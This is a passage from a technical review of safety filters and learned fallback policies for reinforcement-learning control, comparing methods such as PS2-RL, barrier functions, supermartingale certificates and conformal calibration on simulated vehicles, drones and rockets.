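| Fallback policy brakes at half strength | 7.5 m/s | 11.3 m |
| Brakes manage 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 12 m/s | 7.0 m |

A longer horizon and a larger base set both help by giving the fallback policy enough time, but neither shortens the distance that a weak fallback policy needs. The input limits, which the designer usually can't change, affect everything else, including the maximal safe set.

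Lengthening the horizon never removes a state from the protected set. A run that is inside the base set after three seconds is still there after four, because the known controller keeps it there. The protected set stops growing once the horizon is long enough to include every run in which the fallback policy can safely reach the base set.

The price is more computation at every decision. In a backup control barrier function, each sampled point of the rollout also adds constraints. In the filter by Yun and colleagues their number is

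(N + 1)·n_S + n_B + 2m,

where N is the number of steps in the rollout, n_S and n_B are the numbers of inequalities that define the permitted states and the base set, and m is the number of control inputs, each with an upper and a lower limit. Their lane-keeping vehicle has 20 steps, four inequalities for the lane and heading, one for the base set and two inputs, which makes 89 constraints. Looking three seconds ahead instead of one would make it 249.

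The extra constraints may add less computation time than one would expect. Yun and colleagues simulated a drone flying under a ceiling, then added two walls, which raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312. The time per decision rose by about a third, from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds, and the drone has 20 milliseconds between decisions.

### How much a learned fallback policy adds

Yun and colleagues call their method PS2-RL, for "provably safe, yet scalable" reinforcement learning. They first train a fallback policy with the safe-arrival objective and freeze it. Then they train a task policy whose network has the filter as its last layer. They differentiate through the filter's quadratic program to calculate how a change in the network's proposed action would change the action the system takes.

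The fallback policy for the lane-keeping vehicle first trains from states near the base set, an ellipsoid around driving straight along the centre line at 5 m/s. The range of start states widens slightly whenever the policy succeeds in more than 90% of its last 50 runs. The base set extends only 0.21 metres to each side, though the limits on steering and acceleration alone would have allowed one nearly twice as wide.

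Yun and colleagues measured the protected set by simulating the fallback policy from a grid of 4.9 million states. The grid covered the lane, speeds up to 12 m/s and headings up to 60 degrees to either side. They compared the learned policy with an analytic one, which applies the base set's linear controller everywhere. The learned policy safely reached the base set within one second from 33% of the states outside it, compared with 23% for the analytic policy. The learned policy also recovered from 99% of the states that the analytic policy could recover from.

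These percentages are shares of the grid, not of the maximal safe set, and the grid includes many states from which no policy could reach the base set in a second. A vehicle at 12 m/s, for example, can only slow to 7 m/s in that time, which is still too fast for the base set.

Yun and colleagues trained another fallback policy for a three-second horizon and compared its learned set with the maximal safe set, which they computed with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. On the cross-section at 5 m/s, the learned set covered 98.18% of the safe grid points. They raised the discount from 0.92 to 0.98 for this policy, which fits the earlier calculation that a discount of about 0.98 best distinguishes an arrival in 60 steps from one in 61.

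Coverage of 98% leaves almost no room for improvement on that cross-section. But the cross-section is taken at 5 m/s, the speed at the centre of the base set, so the vehicle mainly has to correct its position and heading. Coverage could be lower at 12 m/s. Yun and colleagues give no figure for the analytic policy with a three-second horizon, so it is unclear how much of the coverage comes from training and how much from the longer horizon.

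### A drone under a ceiling

The drone has ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. Its task is to fly a vertical loop that rises half a metre above a three-metre ceiling, so it can't follow the loop exactly without failing. The base set consists of states close to hovering at two metres, and the filter looks two seconds ahead.

Yun and colleagues tested the fallback policies from 3,584 states near those that an unfiltered drone visits when it flies the loop. A grid was impractical, since even 20 points per variable would make ten trillion states.

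| Start states | Analytic policy recovers | Learned policy recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Along the loop, away from the ceiling | 77.7% | 96.1% |
| Within 0.25 m of the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Below the top of the loop | 47.3% | 78.6% |
| All, including states near the base set | 60% | 84% |

The learned policy gains most near the ceiling, where the right manoeuvre depends on which way up the drone is. A drone rising at 3 m/s can stop within 0.46 metres if it is upright and cuts its thrust to let gravity slow it, or within about 0.09 metres if it is upside down and uses full thrust to push itself towards the ground. The analytic policy, a hand-designed controller that slows the drone and steers it back to hovering height, may not make full use of these options.

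The overall figures depend on how many states the researchers drew from each group, so they don't describe the ten-dimensional state space as a whole. Some of the states near the ceiling may also be impossible for any policy to save. The researchers don't report how much the set sizes for either system vary when the fallback policy is retrained, so another training run might give a somewhat larger or smaller set.

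The more serious gap is that both comparisons are with analytic policies, not with a policy trained only to reach the goal. One of the rival methods in the next test, a model predictive shield, comes close to providing the missing comparison because its fallback policy is trained on a shaped reward, but Yun and colleagues don't report the size of its protected set.

### What the task gained

To measure the effect on the task, Yun and colleagues trained the task policy and seven rivals ten times each, and tested every result on 1,000 runs. The vehicle had to follow the weaving path from the earlier penalty example, a wave that swings 2.5 metres to each side of the centre line, although the lane ends at 1.8 metres. The rivals were:

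- two policies trained with soft actor-critic and a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the permitted states
- SAC-Lagrangian and CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), two constrained methods with a limit of zero on the expected number of such steps
- CBF-RL, which filters actions with an explicit barrier function instead of simulating a fallback policy
- model predictive shielding with a learned fallback policy
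- PS2-RL with the analytic fallback policy.

The errors below average the middle half of the ten training runs.

| Method | Lane: safe runs | Lane: sideways error | Loop: safe runs | Loop: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
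| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, analytic fallback | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned fallback | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The wave goes outside the lane, so any vehicle that stays in the lane must have a sideways error of at least 0.35 metres. A vehicle that ignored the wave and drove straight down the middle would have an error of 1.77 metres. Compared with these two errors, CBF-RL hardly follows the wave, and PS2-RL with the learned fallback policy comes within 0.18 metres of the minimum.

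The two PS2-RL rows differ only in the fallback policy, so they give the cleanest comparison in the table. The learned fallback cut the vehicle's sideways error by about 45% and the drone's position error by 56%. The vehicle's speed error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s, but this was a sensible trade because the task reward weights squared sideways errors about 19 times as heavily as squared speed errors.

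The rows for model predictive shielding are harder to interpret. With an exact simulator and a recoverable start, the shield should never fail, yet the vehicle left the permitted states in 2.2% of runs. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between its task and fallback policies caused the failures. The shield's fallback policy may also have been unable to recover from some of the start states, because the researchers chose only starts from which the PS2-RL fallback policy could recover and used the same starts for the other methods. They also trained the shield's task policy without the shield, which probably made its tracking worse.

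CBF-RL's barrier function causes its difficulty with the drone. The ceiling constraint applies only to the thrust, so the filter can't turn the drone to keep it from hitting the ceiling. A simulated fallback policy uses all the inputs, and they all enter the filter's constraints through the simulation's sensitivities.

Adding the two walls, one metre to either side, made the task harder. The drone stayed safe in all 10,000 runs, with a position error of 0.74 metres. Yun and colleagues had to design a new base set and train a new fallback policy for it, which took 43 minutes.

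### When a filter costs the task nothing

Engineers often assume that a filter must reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not if the filter is permissive enough. Their theorem is about a perfect filter, which meets two conditions in every state of the maximal safe set:

1. Whatever action the task policy proposes, the filter's output keeps the system in the maximal safe set.
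2. If the proposed action already does so, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Oh and colleagues prove that a learner using the filter has the same best achievable return as one restricted to policies that never fail. The learner with the filter may propose any action, which passes through the filter before reaching the system.

The proof compares the Bellman equations of the two problems. In the filtered problem, the value of a state is the best result over all proposed actions after filtering. Condition 1 ensures that the filter outputs only safe actions, and condition 2 ensures that the learner can get any safe action through by proposing it. The best result over all proposals is therefore the best result over all safe actions, as in the other problem's Bellman equation. With a discount below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the values are equal. If training ends within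 ε of the best return in the filtered problem, the policy and filter together are also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

The theorem assumes that every run starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also assumes that the learning algorithm converges, which can be proved for tables of states and actions but not for most neural networks. It allows random disturbances, but safety must hold with probability 1, which may be impossible if gusts can be arbitrarily strong.

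The most demanding assumption is that a perfect filter can be built. A filter with a limited fallback policy satisfies the theorem's conditions only for a smaller set of actions. The same proof shows that the learner can match the best policy that uses only actions the filter permits. Yun and colleagues prove a similar result for PS2-RL, and add that the filter does not reduce the best achievable safe performance if some optimal safe policy uses only permitted actions.

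A protected set that is too small can slow the task down, as in the car example. Suppose the car has to stop at the wall as soon as possible, starting 80 metres away at its top speed of 20 m/s. The best safe policy drives on for two seconds and then brakes fully for four, so it takes six seconds. If the filter's fallback policy brakes at half strength, the car is already at the edge of the protected set, so it has to start slowing down at once and takes eight seconds. With this filter, more training cannot recover the two seconds, because the filter blocks every action that would save them.

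Task performance therefore depends on whether the protected set contains the states a good policy would visit, not on the set's total size. For the drone, those states include ones near the ceiling, where the learned fallback policy gained most.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated benchmarks. A small two-wheeled robot has to reach a goal between four pillars or drive quickly around a circle, in both cases without touching the surrounding walls. They trained the task policy with soft actor-critic behind two filters. One simulates a learned fallback policy for up to 100 steps and checks whether the robot comes to a stop. The other uses the critic's value for the current state. The baselines were CPO and soft actor-critic without a filter, which ended each run at the first violation.

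Over five training runs per method, the simulation-based filter had no violations on either task, and the value-based filter had fewer than the baselines. Both filters achieved a final return at least as high as the baselines', and on the circle task the simulation-based filter led to faster learning and a higher return than any other method. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast close to the walls causes many collisions during unfiltered training, and that the filter prevents these wasted attempts.

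These results agree with the theorem but are only a weak test of it. On the goal task, the shortest route often misses the obstacles anyway, so even a fairly restrictive filter might reduce performance only a little. Yun and colleagues designed their tasks to push the system against the limits, and the fallback policy made a large difference there.

Neither filter was perfect. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy only to avoid failure, and it happened to learn to slow down or turn on the spot near obstacles. For the value-based filter, they tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations, so its results look somewhat better than they would on a new task. The violation counts also exclude violations during the fallback policy's training, which took two million steps, while the task policies took 100,000 to 150,000. Those violations would matter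 on a physical robot, though they hardly do in a simulator.

### Training with the filter switched on

The theorem assumes that the filter is active both during and after training. Yun and colleagues tested how much this matters with the drone, comparing the best-tracking of their ten trained policies with two variants over 1,000 runs each.

| Filter in training | Filter in use | Safe runs | Position error | Velocity error |
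|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 0.50 m | 0.63 m/s |
| No | Yes | 100% | 0.91 m | 1.12 m/s |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0.84 m | 2.11 m/s |

(The position error of 0.91 metres follows from the reported improvement of 45.2%.)

Training with the filter reduced the errors in position, velocity and orientation by 41 to 45% compared with adding it only after training. Adding it later therefore gave errors 69 to 82% larger, which the paper's main text understates as "41-45% worse tracking".

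A policy trained without the filter keeps choosing actions that would break through the ceiling, and the filter corrects them one at a time without planning the rest of the loop. A policy trained with the filter can account for these corrections, but it also comes to depend on them. When run without the filter, it broke through the ceiling every time, by about half a metre on average, so training with the filter does not make a policy safe on its own.

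The size of the benefit is uncertain. The comparison uses a single training run, chosen because it tracked best. The policy from that run also started as a copy of the unfiltered policy and trained for another 1.5 million steps, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

The test also doesn't show whether the learner needs to differentiate through the filter. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so their task policy learns by trial and error what the filter does to its proposed actions. In theory, this leads to the same best return, but differentiating through the filter might reach it faster. Training a third variant of the drone policy with their method would show whether it does, and by how much.

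### Several fallback policies at once

Giving the filter more than one fallback policy can also enlarge the protected set. A state is then protected if at least one of the policies can bring the system safely from there to a base set. In the earlier example of a point mass that always steers below a forbidden disk, a second policy that steers above the disk would add the states from which only steering above works.

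The combined set is still control-invariant because the system can follow whichever policy protects its current state. The filter may switch policies, as long as the new one also passes the check.

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2023) use this to train a fallback policy without any failures during training. They start with several hand-designed policies, each with its own small base set, and add a neural network policy. They train the network on the rollout score that defines a backup control barrier function, with the union of the base sets as the target. At first the network may recover from hardly any states, but the hand-designed policies still protect the states they can recover from. As the network improves, the protected set grows and the learner can safely explore further. A bad update can shrink the set, but never below what the hand-designed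 policies cover.

A barrier function for the combined set needs the highest score among the policies, which has kinks where the highest-scoring policy changes. Rabiee and Safari replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations, chosen so that, with a safety margin, the approximate set never includes a state outside the true set. The margin covers the time between sampled points of the rollout. It equals half the sampling interval times the maximum speed at which the state can change times the maximum rate at which clearance changes with the state. For a car at 20 m/s with points 0.1 seconds apart, the margin is one metre.

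Each additional policy needs its own rollout at every decision, so it has to protect enough new states to be worth the time. In the lane-keeping test, adding the analytic policy to the learned one would raise the protected share of the grid only from 32.6% to about 32.8%, because the learned policy already recovers from 99% of the states the analytic policy can recover from.

A policy trained for early arrival and one trained for clearance might complement each other. A filter that simulates both would accept a state if either run passes, so the designer wouldn't have to choose one objective for the whole state space.

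## Certificates for whole regions and under disturbance

A simulated run of the fallback policy covers only one starting state, and only if the simulator is exact. A robot's position estimate may be off by up to ten centimetres, and wind may push the robot off the simulated path. An engineer may also want to know before deployment which part of the state space the filter will protect. Each of these cases requires a finite number of checks that together cover infinitely many possible runs.

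### How far one checked run reaches

Suppose the reach-avoid score of a run changes by at most L when its starting state moves by one unit. If a checked run scores −m, every run that starts within a distance of m/L also succeeds. With L = 2, a margin of m = 0.05 covers a ball of radius 0.025 around the checked starting state, and m = 0.40 covers one of radius 0.20.

The difference grows quickly with the number of state variables. Take a region two units wide in every variable, and measure distance by the largest difference in any one variable, so that each ball is a cube:

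| State variables | Checks with a margin of 0.05 | Checks with a margin of 0.40 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64,000 | 125 | 512 |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 15,625 | 262,144 |

These margins are the clearances of the tight and wide paths from the earlier example, so a policy trained for clearance can take far less work to certify. But L depends on how long the run lasts. If each time step can multiply the distance between two runs by a factor of a, two runs that start r apart can be r·aᵏ apart at step k.

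Take the same timings as before (steps 5 and 10 for the tight path's obstacle and arrival, steps 7 and 14 for the wide path's) and a target 0.5 m deep. The ball around the start must be small enough for every run in it to clear the obstacle and still end in the target:

| Growth per step, a | Radius, tight path | Radius, wide path | Checks for the tight path relative to the wide one, 3 variables | The same, 6 variables |
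|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.050 m | 0.400 m | 512 | 262,144 |
| 1.1 | 0.031 m | 0.132 m | 76 | about 5,800 |
| 1.2 | 0.020 m | 0.039 m | 7 | 53 |
| 1.3 | 0.0135 m | 0.0127 m | 0.8 | 0.7 |

At a growth of 1.3, the tight path takes slightly less work to certify, because the uncertainty on the wide path becomes larger than the target before the robot reaches it. Clearance therefore saves the most work in systems where small differences stay small, while arriving early can matter more in very unstable ones.

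### A certificate for a learned policy

Li and colleagues (2024) use the same reasoning and add disturbances. They train a control network against a disturbance network, together with a critic that learns the value with discounted margins.

Li and colleagues don't rely on the critic afterwards, since training often stops at an imperfect solution even when the critic nearly satisfies its equation. Their certificate needs only the control network:

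1. Simulate the policy for T steps without disturbance and record its controls.
2. Calculate how far the real state could be from the simulated one at each step.
3. Raise the failure and target margins at each step by the most that this distance could change them.
4. Accept the whole ball of starting states if, at some step, the raised target margin is negative and no raised failure margin has reached zero by then.

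If the real start is within ε of the simulated one and every disturbance has size at most w, the distance in item 2 is at most

Δₜ = aᵗε + bw(1 + a + … + aᵗ⁻¹),

where b is the most by which a unit of disturbance can move the next state.

This calculation doesn't use the learned disturbance, which is an advantage because a learned opponent can miss winning moves, as the defender in the attack-defence game did in a third of the tested states. A bound on all disturbances covers every disturbance, including those a learned opponent would miss.

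The calculation keeps the recorded controls fixed, so it doesn't account for the policy's ability to correct deviations. The proof also covers only those controls, not what the policy would do after a gust. A filter that relies on the proof must play the controls back until it has certified a newer plan.

A second version of the certificate uses a set of inequalities to describe the states the system could be in at each step. It searches that set for the state closest to failure and the state furthest from the target, using second-order cone programming, a type of optimisation that standard solvers handle reliably. This version can accept more states because it distinguishes between directions, but it takes longer. Both versions ran ten times a second in the experiments.

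### A drone race and a highway

One test was a race between two small drones, with 12 state variables for their positions and velocities. The controlled drone started behind and had to overtake before a gate of 0.3 m radius, while staying out of the other drone's propeller wash. The other drone's acceleration could differ from the prediction by up to 0.1 m/s². The second test, with 10 state variables, simulated one car overtaking another while a third approached from the opposite direction.

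The certificates covered balls of radius 0.1, over 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the cars. Li and colleagues used a discount of 0.95, and at that discount their theorem guarantees a smooth value function only if a is below about 1.053. At that limit, an initial difference of 0.1 grows to 0.22 in 15 steps and 0.47 in 30, even without disturbances. The drone's target extends 0.3 m to each side of the gate's centre line, so the cruder certificate might accept a run only if it passes within about 8 cm of that line.

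Li and colleagues compared success rates under random disturbances for starting states drawn from the learned set and from the part that the cone-programming version had certified.

| Method | Drones, learned set | Drones, certified set | Cars, learned set | Cars, certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 88.9% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 80.1% | 99.5% | 91.5% | 88.5% |
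| DDPG-Lagrangian | 62.8% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| CPO | Did not converge | Did not converge | 95.7% | 94.5% |

The paper plots the volumes of the learned and certified sets but doesn't give the numbers. For the drones, the policy failed in 11% of runs that started in the learned set, so certification presumably removes at least about 11% of that set. On the highway, the three rival methods did worse in the certified set than in the learned one, so the certified states aren't simply the easy ones.

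The researchers also flew the drones from 50 certified starts, and the overtaking drone succeeded from all of them. They excluded a few crashes caused by weak batteries or failures of the motion-capture system. That is reasonable in a test of the theorem, but it also shows how much the guarantee depends on which disturbances the certificate includes. This certificate covers errors in the other drone's acceleration but not weak batteries.

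The time to compute one certificate grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but the number of balls needed to cover a region grows exponentially. Covering a twelve-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 750 billion balls of radius 0.1, based on volume alone. At ten certificates per second, this would take about 2,400 years. Certifying the region around the current state during operation is much more practical, and it suits a filter whose sensors have small errors.

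The drones and cars also took longer to reach their targets when the discount factor was higher. A low discount factor shrank the learned set because it reduced the value of reaching the target late.

### Supermartingales: a bound on the chance of failure

Worst-case bounds become very conservative over long runs. If wind can move a robot by up to 1 cm per step, it could move the robot a metre in 100 steps. But if the pushes are independent and equally likely to have any size and direction within that limit, the total displacement along one axis will rarely exceed 17 cm.

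Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, developed a certificate for such random disturbances. It is a function Φ of the state, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, that falls on average as the system moves towards its target. To prove a success probability of at least p, it has to meet four conditions:

1. Φ is never negative.
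2. Φ is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. Φ is at least 1/(1 − p) in every failure state.
4. In every state outside the target where Φ is at most 1/(1 − p), its average after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount ε > 0.

For example, a robot on a line moves one place towards its target with probability 0.8 and one place away with probability 0.2. The target is at position 0, the failure set begins at 5, and the robot starts at 2. The function Φ(x) = 3ˣ⁻² works:

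| Position | 1 | 2 (start) | 3 | 4 | 5 (failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ now | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Average Φ after the next step | 0.29 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 7.8 | – |

We can stop each run when the robot reaches the target or Φ reaches 27. The average of Φ over all runs starts at 1 and never rises. If more than one run in 27 reached 27, those runs alone would push the average above 1. The probability that a run never stops is zero, because otherwise the average would keep falling by at least ε and end up negative. The robot therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least 26/27, or 96.3%.

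The exact probability is 98.5%, about two percentage points above this certificate's bound. A steeper function, with 3.9 in place of 3, raises the bound to 98.3%. By the same argument, a start where Φ is 0.5 has at most half the permitted chance of failure, and the average run lasts at most Φ/ε steps.

For robots with nonlinear dynamics, Žikelić and colleagues train two neural networks, one for the policy and one for Φ, to reduce violations of the conditions at a set of sample states. A verifier then checks the whole state space for violations. If it finds one, it adds that state to the samples and training resumes. The next check uses a finer grid. The loop ends when the verifier finds no violation or time runs out.

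The verifier can't check every state, so it checks condition 4 at grid points and demands a larger fall there. With grid spacing τ, the fall has to exceed τK, where

K = L_Φ (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1),

and the three L's limit how fast Φ, the dynamics and the policy can change. If they are 2, 1.1 and 3, K is 10.8, so a spacing of 0.01 requires an average fall of more than 0.108 at each point. The fall plays the same part here as clearance does in the covering calculation. Minimum-time policies, whose actions often jump, have a very large L_π and need a much finer grid. The training therefore penalises steep networks.

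The table gives the highest probabilities the method could prove within three hours. The baseline first learns a function that proves arrival and then derives a safety bound from it.

| Task | Baseline | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% |

These are lower bounds, so the policies may succeed more often, but they are weak guarantees for a fallback policy that may have to run many times. If each use succeeds with a probability of at least 93.3%, the guaranteed probability that ten uses all succeed is only 50%.

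The policies were first trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 in the target and −1 in the failure set. Žikelić and colleagues also tried to certify policies trained for only 20 rounds instead of 100. With the policy fixed, the loop failed on all three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. They conclude that a suitable reward isn't enough for a guarantee. But these policies were deliberately undertrained, so the test doesn't show that well-trained ones would need the same repair.

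The probability applies to each starting state separately and has no time limit. It is taken over random disturbances, which must be drawn independently at each step from a distribution the designer specifies. A steady crosswind violates this independence unless the model includes the wind as a state variable.

### Certifying a share of a set by sampling

Random sampling avoids the exponential growth of a grid, but it supports a weaker claim. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random states from a learned safe set, simulate the policy from each and count the failures. Suppose there are k of them, and ε and β satisfy

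Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, with the sum from i = 0 to k.

Then, with confidence 1 − β, the policy fails from at most a fraction ε of the states in the set. The sum is the probability of k or fewer failures if the true failure fraction were ε.

If no run fails, the condition is (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. Showing that the policy succeeds from at least 99.99% of a set, with β = 10⁻¹⁶, takes about 368,000 runs, regardless of how many state variables the system has.

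Lin and Bansal derive the result in two ways. Scenario optimisation treats each sample as a constraint and bounds the share of unseen constraints that a solution would violate. Conformal prediction ranks the errors in past samples and uses the ranking to bound the next error. Lin and Bansal also prove that the standard form of conformal prediction, which sets some data aside for calibration, reduces to scenario optimisation.

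An earlier method by the same researchers could certify a set only if no sampled run failed. On a collision-avoidance problem with three cars and nine state variables, allowing failures raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 (presumably as a share of the state space), while the guaranteed safe share fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

The remaining failures may still be harmful in a filter, because nothing limits where they are. In nine dimensions, a cube with sides 36% as long as a larger cube's fills 0.01% of the larger cube's volume. All the failures could lie in one such block, and the main controller might steer into it. The guarantee applies only to starting states drawn from the test distribution. If the deployed system visited some parts of the set up to 50 times as often as the test did, a failure share of 0.01% could become 0.5%.

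The method also worked on a reach-avoid problem, in which a rocket with six state variables must reach a landing zone without entering no-go zones. At first, no threshold on the critic's value gave a set that met the 99.99% requirement, so the certified volume was zero. Lin and Bansal then retrained the critic to predict the outcomes of simulated runs of the same policy, giving optimistic errors a thousand times the weight of pessimistic ones. This raised the certified volume to 0.19.

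The policy hadn't changed and could already land the rocket from those states, but the critic had not distinguished them from states where the policy failed. Retraining gained much less on two simpler problems, 2.3% for the three cars and 9.6% for a rocket without no-go zones. None of these runs included disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Calibrating the whole filter

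A guarantee for the fallback policy alone doesn't cover a system that switches between two controllers according to an unreliable critic. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrate the switch and then test the whole system.

Calibration involves running the filtered system many times, picking one random state from each run, and simulating the fallback policy from there. This shows how much the critic overestimated safety in each state. The filter then switches to the fallback whenever the predicted safety margin is smaller than q, an allowance that the overestimate exceeded in a fraction α of the calibration states.

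This guarantees that the critic's error stays within the allowance with a probability of about 1 − α. The guarantee requires the states the system meets in operation to be exchangeable with the calibration states, meaning their order carries no information. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may fail, because a new switching threshold changes which states the system visits.

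The second stage avoids that problem by testing the finished filter together with its main controller, from starting states drawn from the deployment distribution. It then applies the same counting argument as Lin and Bansal to bound the share of complete runs that fail. This bound holds only for that distribution and that main controller, so the test must be repeated whenever the controller changes. A simulation check with an exact model, by contrast, protects the system whichever controller is used.

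The experiments used the highway problem from Li and colleagues and five critics that were trained only to avoid failure and differed only in their random initial weights. In the combined filter, the main controller keeps control if at least one critic rates the next state as safe after its allowance is subtracted. Otherwise, the filter uses the fallback policy of the critic with the largest remaining margin.

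| Filter, with α = 0.06 | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Each critic alone | 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6% |
| All five, choosing a fallback policy once per intervention | 6% |
| All five, choosing again at every step | 4% |

The ensemble performed almost as well as the best critic, even though it included a very poor one. The paper describes the ensemble as matching the best critic, but in its table that critic failed in one of 50 runs (2%) and the ensemble in two. Two failures in 50 runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 12%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no failures.

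A larger allowance didn't always make the system safer. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that an overcautious filter calls the fallback policy in states far from danger, which were rare in its training. Consistent with this, the critic with 22% violations had the largest allowance. But a large allowance is also a sign that the critic was already inaccurate, which could itself explain the violations, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

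### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, drop the exchangeability assumption by adjusting the allowance as the system runs. After each step, the filter compares the critic's prediction with an updated estimate based on the next state. It counts an error if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current allowance, and then updates

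αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The allowance is the level that a fraction αₜ of past overestimates exceeded. Errors lower αₜ, which raises the allowance and makes the filter intervene sooner. If errors pile up, the allowance becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over.

After T steps, the average error rate differs from α by at most

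(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT).

With α and α₁ at 5% and λ at 0.05, this is 20/T, or 2% after 1,000 steps, so the error rate over those steps is at most 7%. The bound holds for any sequence of states, including ones unlike the training data. In tests on a simulated car and a Safety Gymnasium task, the adaptive filter had fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

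However, this guarantee counts an error only when two estimates from the same critic disagree. If the critic was never trained on a certain kind of obstacle, its estimates can agree until the system collides with one. The guarantee also limits only the average error rate, so a 5% limit over 1,000 steps would allow 50 errors in a row. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and don't claim that the fallback policy is safe.

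### Learning the probability itself

With random disturbances, a critic can also estimate the probability of safe arrival directly. Fontanari and colleagues do this with temporal-difference learning, which moves each state's estimate towards the estimate one step later. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* uses lower bounds on this probability, which it calls reach-avoid probability certificates.

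One such certificate is the safe-arrival value, averaged over random outcomes. Discounting can only lower the score of a successful run, so this average can't exceed the probability of safe arrival.

A second certificate gives the critic a denser learning signal by returning to the two margins:

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γ · average of V(s₊) } }.

Here g is M in the failure set and −M elsewhere, while l is −M in the target and positive outside it, where it can vary with the distance to the target. If V(s) is negative, the probability of reaching the target safely is at least −V(s)/M.

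The denser signal makes the bound looser. Suppose a policy always reaches step 19 safely, and the next step brings it into the target with probability 0.9 and into the failure set with probability 0.1. The margin version charges M for a failure, so it loses that 10% twice:

| Discount | Bound from the safe-arrival value | Bound from the margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32% | 29% |
| 0.99 | 74% | 65% |
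| 0.999 | 88% | 78% |

At γ = 0.95, most of the looseness in the bound comes from discounting. The paper's correction factor is the average of γᴺ over successful runs, and dividing by its exact value would still give a valid lower bound. But the algorithm has to estimate the factor, and an estimate that is too low would overstate the probability. A trained critic also has errors, so the bound is proven only for the exact solution of the equation. For a trained network, someone would still have to verify the bound on a grid or test it by sampling.

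### When the dynamics are learned too

So far, every proof and every simulated test has assumed a model of how the system moves, but some robots have to learn that model as well. The tests by Huriot and colleagues use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from a compressed description of camera images. They point out that one compressed state may correspond to several real ones, not all of them equally safe.

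If the model's error per step has a known bound, Li and colleagues' certificate can cover it as a disturbance. If accumulated error grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, a new error of 1 cm at each step can add up to 22 cm after 15 steps and 66 cm after 30.

The bound is hard to find because a test on recorded data measures the error only in states like the recorded ones, and a fallback policy may be needed where there is no data. Huriot and colleagues describe an earlier method, UNISafe, that adds to the failure set the states where the world model is too uncertain before training the critic, so the policy learns to avoid them. Huriot and colleagues object that this can also rule out unfamiliar regions that are safe.

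More simulated runs won't reveal the model's error, because they all use the same model. For the car on the wet road, every start at 20 m/s between 40 and 44.4 metres from the wall passes in simulation but crashes in reality. Runs on the real system would reveal the error, but even the 3,000 needed to claim a failure rate below 0.1% are a lot for a physical robot, and each failure could destroy it.
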